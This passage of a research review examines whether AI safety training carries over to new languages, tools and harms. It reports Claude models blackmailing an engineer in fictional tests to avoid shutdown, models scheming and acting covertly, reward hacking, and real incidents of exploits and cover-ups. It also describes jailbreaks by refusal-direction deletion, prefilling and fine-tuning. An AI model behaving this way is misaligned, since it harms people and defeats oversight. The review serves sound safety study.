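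The 8B model's results complicate their conclusion, since English-only training left the model safer in low-resource languages than training in all twelve languages did. This may be partly because the model switched languages. After English-only training, the share of its answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Transfer also depended on direction. An 8B model trained only in English had a harm rate of 6.2% in Latvian, while one trained only in Latvian had a rate of 35.0% in English. All of these models had been through safety training before other developers removed their refusals, so training on a few thousand pairs may have restored an old behaviour instead of teaching a new one.

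*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that deleting the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activations, disabled refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik even when the direction was computed from English prompts. Deleting directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no measurable effect, even in the same language. Refusal seems to rely on a mechanism shared across the languages, which harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik barely activate.

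*How I Aligned Your Model* translated HarmBench requests into up to 60 languages and paired them with harmless versions of the same sentences. It found no single pattern across current open models.

| Model | Harm rate, English | Harm rate, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
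| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo has the highest harm rate after translation, although in an English test it would appear perfectly safe and Llama would appear the least safe. Qwen's result shows that a model can be safe across languages without refusing much. GPT-OSS also has a low harm rate, but it often refuses harmless requests. The refusal figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

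Training in 44 languages improved safety almost as much in languages absent from the training set as in those it included. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, fine-tuning followed by DPO cut the multilingual harm rate from 21.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.7% to 19.8%. Breadth of training may again be important, because when *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) limited training to high-resource languages, Qwen3-8B still had a harm rate of 23.39% on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages.

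### Refusing in words while calling a tool

A chat model's refusal is its whole response, but an agent can act before it writes anything to the user. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in writing also refuse to act on them. They gave models a tool that fetches a web page and 296 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with the address of a relevant page. All figures below are shares of these requests. For the closed models, the study reports only the harmful answers that followed a tool call.

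| Model | Called the tool | Called it and answered harmfully | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.1% | 19.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 29.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
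| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 78.7% |

The three closed models fetched the page for 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers less often. Mistral 7B rarely used the tool, but it answered most of the harmful requests without it. Neither tool calls nor answers are an adequate measure of safety on their own.

In the open models, 33.6% of the tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. This is fairly harmless when the tool only reads a page, but a tool that sends email or moves money could do damage before the user reads the refusal.

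To see whether training on text could change this, Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned the seven open models on 80 harmful requests paired with short stock refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with answers from GPT-4o. None of the examples involved a tool. The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell most in Mistral Nemo, by 61.5 percentage points. It fell by 54.8 points in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. All three models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

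The other four runs did not show clean transfer. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls, but its calls on harmless requests also fell, to 80.7%. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained only once, with one set of settings, so better tuning might fix some of these problems.

The training and test requests both came from HarmBench, so the experiment tests a new setting but not new kinds of harm. It shows that refusals learned from text can carry over to tool use, but not reliably.

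### Whether models can adapt to new attacks

A developer could accept that new forms will get through and retrain the model whenever one appears. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, automate much of that work with a method called SGASA:

1. People supply a small set of labelled examples, both harmful prompts that use the new attack and harmless prompts that resemble them.
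2. The model generates more prompts of both kinds and writes a guideline for telling them apart.
3. It applies the guideline, rewrites it four times in response to its own mistakes and keeps the version that scores best by its own evaluation.
4. It answers prompts with the guideline in view, then trains on the correct answers without it. An optional DPO stage targets the errors that remain.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 200 harmful and 200 harmless examples derived from WildJailbreak. They did not train on MaliciousEducator, which disguises harmful requests as teaching material. The table shows results after fine-tuning, without the guideline in the prompt.

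| | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, WildJailbreak | 51.4% | 10.0% | 47.6% | 5.7% |
| Harm rate, MaliciousEducator | 93.3% | 22.2% | 97.8% | 13.3% |
| Harm rate, HarmBench | 63.0% | 41.0% | 60.0% | 33.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | 3.3% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 19.1% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 2.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The large drop on MaliciousEducator is good evidence that a rule learned from one attack pattern can help with another. Only part of the gain came from the models refusing more readily. By the same rough calculation as for the models trained on political persuasion, $d'$ on WildJailbreak rises from about 1.8 to 2.3 in the 8B model and from 1.8 to 2.5 in the 14B model, so both also became better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. DPO mostly shifted the balance between two kinds of error,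 answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

A weak model may write a poor safety guideline. Qwen3-4B's guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, while the 8B model's guideline required refusing harmful actions even in fiction. With the 8B model's guideline in its prompt, the 4B model's average score for safety and helpfulness on WildJailbreak rose from 0.776 to 0.928.

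SGASA also needs someone to notice the new attack and label the first examples, so it can shorten the period of exposure but not prevent it. Attackers can also adapt. Wang and colleagues ran two automated attacks that revised their prompts against each trained model, using about 12 queries per harmful request. The most resistant trained version in each test complied with 28% to 58% of requests, compared with 54% to 84% for the original models.

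## Training traits and reasons instead of harm categories

Retraining a model after each new attack can only address failures that someone has already noticed. Several newer methods try to avoid this limit by training something that could apply to any request: a habit of consulting written rules, a trait such as honesty, or the reasons behind good behaviour. Tests that differ more from the training give better evidence of whether these methods work on unseen harms, but few of the tests involve a new category of harm.

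### Reasoning over written rules

In constitutional AI, the assistant never sees the principles that shape its training. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI changed this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules in two stages:

1. The model receives a prompt along with the relevant rules, and reasons about how they apply before it answers. A judge model that also has the rules discards poor answers. The model then trains on the remaining reasoning and answers without the rules in the prompt, so it has to recall them.
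2. During reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the rules scores new answers, and these scores become the reward.

A model trained on a rule against helping with fraud could apply it to a scheme that no training prompt described. Guan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training a model only on unencoded English prompts. Its safe behavior generalized well to jailbreaks in other languages and in encodings such as Base64. These were new forms of known harms, though, and the rules covered only what their writers had thought to include.

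In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested a model on tasks further from its training data. They trained OpenAI's o3 on rules against covert actions, such as lying to users or secretly sabotaging a task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's reasoning also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

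### Rewarding traits in ordinary conversations

Rules describe particular situations, while a trait such as honesty could affect behaviour in any situation. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this idea at OpenAI. They first looked for signs that such traits exist by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If a few traits controlled most behaviour, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the others.

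The evidence for this was real but weak. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, whereas unrelated scores would give between −0.019 and 0.029. A single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. Most of the differences between models were therefore specific to particular tests. Even two tests of reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) did not correlate strongly.

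The researchers then wrote descriptions of 15 traits and 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). The domains range from health and law to creative writing. A language model received one trait and one domain at a time and generated a realistic conversation and criteria for a good answer.

In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a study the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward a clear retraction and penalise invented references. In another, a user wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, before a VIP visit. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change and includes a way to reverse any update. Neither user asks for anything harmful, so flatly refusing either request would be a poor answer.

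These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline was trained from the same starting model with the same amount of computation, but only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

### What the control runs rule out

The more important comparison used 53 evaluations that the researchers had not built for this study. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. After the correction, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were significant.

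They also trained three other versions, each with a different 5% of the data or a different reward for it.

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Trait criteria | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
| All except health and science | Trait criteria | Similar gains on health evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, 14 significantly, with 1 significant regression |
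| All 12 domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

Extra training does not explain the gains, because the baseline model used the same amount of computation. The run without health and science shows that health scores did not rise only because the model had practised on health conversations.

The model trained only on health conversations provides the strictest test of transfer to distant domains. It scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline, although none of the added conversations concerned code. Its score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Its 3.7-point gain on a test of general misalignment was not significant.

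The helpfulness run used the same prompts as the main run but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It produced no significant improvement on the 10 evaluations, while the main run, which rewarded trait criteria, significantly improved 7 of them. The conversations alone were therefore not enough to cause the improvement. However, criteria written for each conversation may also be more precise than a general helpfulness score, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the traits and how much from more careful grading.

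These runs don't rule out a close link between what the training rewarded and what the tests measured. A medical conversation and a coding task look different, but in both a model can be rewarded for admitting that it doesn't know or can't do something. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis, since a few broad traits are meant to affect many tests.

This study leaves a large gap in the evidence on unseen harms. Most of its evaluations measure honesty, deception, reward hacking or the quality of health advice. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, is closer to a test of refusal, and the trait-trained model did better on it. But no run removed a harm category from the model's safety training and then tested it, so the study has no recovered share to compare with the Mistral experiments. It also does not establish whether a model that has become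 more honest about its coding results will refuse more requests for toxins.

### How much of the gain came from refusals

The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline, with refusal rates of 23.9% versus 13.2% across the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday conversations. On a set of medical questions, refusals rose from 0.7% to 8.5%, which is harder to justify than a rise on prompts that invite misconduct.

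The researchers compared the models only on prompts that neither refused, to see whether refusals explained the better scores. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 evaluations measure the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 is 0.061.

The result also varies by behaviour. Among prompts that neither model refused, the score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose by 0.218, so refusals can't account for that gain. Among these prompts, the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning fell by 0.003 and the score on a test of scheming rose by 0.002, so refusals may explain much of the improvement on those two tests. This comparison is inconclusive because excluding refused prompts may exclude those where the models differ most.

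Another concern is that the model may behave better only when a prompt looks like a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model therefore improved on prompts from real users too, but by much less than on artificial ones.

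The trained behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. The second comparison doesn't show that the traits made the difference, because standard reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

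### Which lessons carried over in Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at Anthropic, prompted by Claude 4 models that sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude's harmlessness training at the time consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this training had not taught the models how to act as agents, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

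Their first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests. They generated situations in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, kept the transcripts in which it declined, and fine-tuned the model on them. For another version, they gave the model an instruction about ethics while it wrote its answers, then removed the instruction before training. These answers discussed the model's values openly instead of just passing over the unethical option.

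In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. For example, a user might ask for help with a dispute over the copyright of AI-generated content. Claude wrote a first answer, then rewrote it using the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

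| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The two best datasets did equally well on these scenarios. In separate automated audits, however, the model trained on advice had the best overall result, while training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. It was trained on artificial scenarios of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

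The reasons in the answers seem to have mattered a lot. Both sets of similar scenarios showed an assistant acting well, but the set with ethical reasoning cut misbehaviour by 19 points and the other by 7. The final rewrite of the advice made an even larger difference. This fits the persona account, but the rewrite changed more than the stated reasons, so the effect could also reflect better writing in general.

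Training on text that contained no conversations also helped. The researchers trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. However, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

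Varying the setting of the training prompts also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to existing prompts but left the users' harmful requests unchanged. Although the tools were never needed, scores on the agent scenarios improved faster than with the plain prompts, which suggests a simple way to narrow the gap between refusing in text and behaving safely with tools.

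These experiments concern an AI's own conduct, so they provide little evidence about which user requests it will refuse. The test scenarios also became less independent over time, because Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their datasets on the same scenarios. A dataset chosen this way may suit those scenarios unusually well. The audits provide a partial check on this.

### Anthropic's later assessment

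Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, described problems that remained. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey wrote that researchers increasingly need interpretability methods to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

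These incidents are consistent with the earlier findings. Kutasov and colleagues had found that the most obvious form of training improved test scores without improving behaviour elsewhere, and they warned that their tests could not rule out harmful actions in other situations. The incidents could have had causes other than a failure of alignment training to carry over. But Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and unwanted behaviour still occurred, so it is hard to treat those methods as a general solution.

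Lindsey raises another difficulty for training on reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model could write a sound ethical argument while something else determines what it does. Some forms of training on rules or reasons use a judge that reads only the written argument. Such a judge would then reward the argument even though it didn't determine the model's behavior.

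### Why removing harmful text was not enough

If a model's behavior depends on its pretraining wherever its safety training has a gap, developers could try to make pretraining safer, most simply by removing harmful text. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the limits of this approach in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes in which the researchers controlled every fact given to the model.

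Each fact can be stated in two directions. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning about a side effect. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" is an answer for someone who wants to cause heart failure, so the researchers count it as harmful. For safe outcomes, such as lower blood pressure, both directions are harmless.

Researchers removed every harmful sentence from the training text and trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch on the rest. The model could still use the warnings to learn that drug B causes heart failure, and the harmless facts to learn how to get from an outcome to a drug that causes it. This let it answer harmful questions that its training text had never answered.

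After safety training, every version refused direct requests. The researchers then tried to get past the refusals by writing the start of the model's answer or by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Treatment of the harmful text | Answer already begun | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten to describe the outcome as dangerous | 43.0% | 62.0% |
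| Removed, along with all other text about unsafe outcomes | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Removed, with safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Removing all mention of unsafe outcomes worked, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. The version with reflections kept the warnings and reached 75.00%.

The experiment shows how a model can be capable of a harm that is absent from its training text. It is small and simple, so it offers limited evidence about real models. In MedSafetyWorld, a harmful answer is a harmless fact reversed, while building a weapon may take many facts and practical skills that are easier to keep out of the data. But the problem is likely to be common, because the information that makes warnings about poisons, scams and software flaws useful also makes them dangerous.

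### Judgements inserted into pretraining text

The reflections in that experiment are short safety judgements. For real text, Li and colleagues split documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small safety classifier to label each one as safe or unsafe. The label follows the passage, and an "unsafe" label includes a type of harm and a signal to stop writing. The model therefore learns to judge text while learning to predict it. Later training keeps the same format so that the model also judges its own answers.

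Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained this way on 100 billion tokens, resisted attacks better than models with standard pretraining. To isolate the effect of pretraining, the researchers also compared them with models given reflections only in later training. Those models recognised 80.35% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.22% for models given reflections in both stages. However, the share of "unsafe" labels that were correct was lower with reflections in both stages, at 94.89% compared with 97.75%.

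This probably helps with harms missing from the later safety data, because pretraining text covers far more subjects. But the labels come from a classifier with its own list of harm types. If the classifier doesn't recognise a harm, the reflections will teach the model that the text is safe.

The protection also depends on who controls the model. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the developer added a few safety examples to the customer's fine-tuning data and prompted the model to start each answer with a reflection. Without these measures, attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time. Nobody can enforce the measures once the weights are public.

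### Values installed from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) replaced the labels with first-person moral comments. A language model read part of a document and wrote a reflection that cited articles from a constitution. The researchers added these reflections to about 10% of their documents, split equally by length between harmful and harmless text, so that the model they trained would not associate values only with harm. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training mix.

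The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and varied when the training data included reflections. One model's data included them throughout pretraining, another's only near the end, and a third's in both periods. The other two models were trained without reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents. All five then went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

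The timing of the reflections mattered most for moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them, knowing that patients could lose access to the drug if it does. Models that saw reflections from the start of training chose the risky option less often, but adding the same reflections late brought no improvement. The advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 points in a smaller version of the experiment to 19 points in the larger one.

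Reflections seen late in training were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, and they worked better than reflections seen only from the start. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure strengthens refusal. If so, a model's readiness to refuse and the values it applies to an unfamiliar choice may depend on different parts of training. However, the dilemma test is weaker evidence about behaviour because, like ALMoST's harmlessness test, it only compares the probabilities a model gives to two written options.

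An earlier post on the project, by Minder, Jiao and colleagues, includes a test closer to a held-out harm category. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers that cited the constitution, in the style of deliberative alignment, but removed every answer that cited a chosen article. When a prompt called for that article, models with reflections in pretraining still cited it 4% to 41% of the time, depending on the article, while models without reflections never did.

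A principle from pretraining can therefore reappear in an assistant whose later training left it out. The low end of the range is close to failure, though, and an assistant can cite a principle without acting on it. The pretraining reflections had also covered the principle, so it was new only to the later stage. A harm that the constitution's writers overlooked would be missing from both stages.

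These early results came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers now recommend their full paper instead. In the early experiment, but not in the full paper, late reflections gave less protection against jailbreaks than reflections from the start. Model size or the different set of attacks could explain the change.

The post also reports that the benefit can vanish if fine-tuning marks the assistant's turn with a different token from the one that introduced the reflections in pretraining. With the same token, attack success for the model pretrained with reflections was about 60% lower than for a comparable model. With a different token, it was 8% higher, even though both fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained weights.
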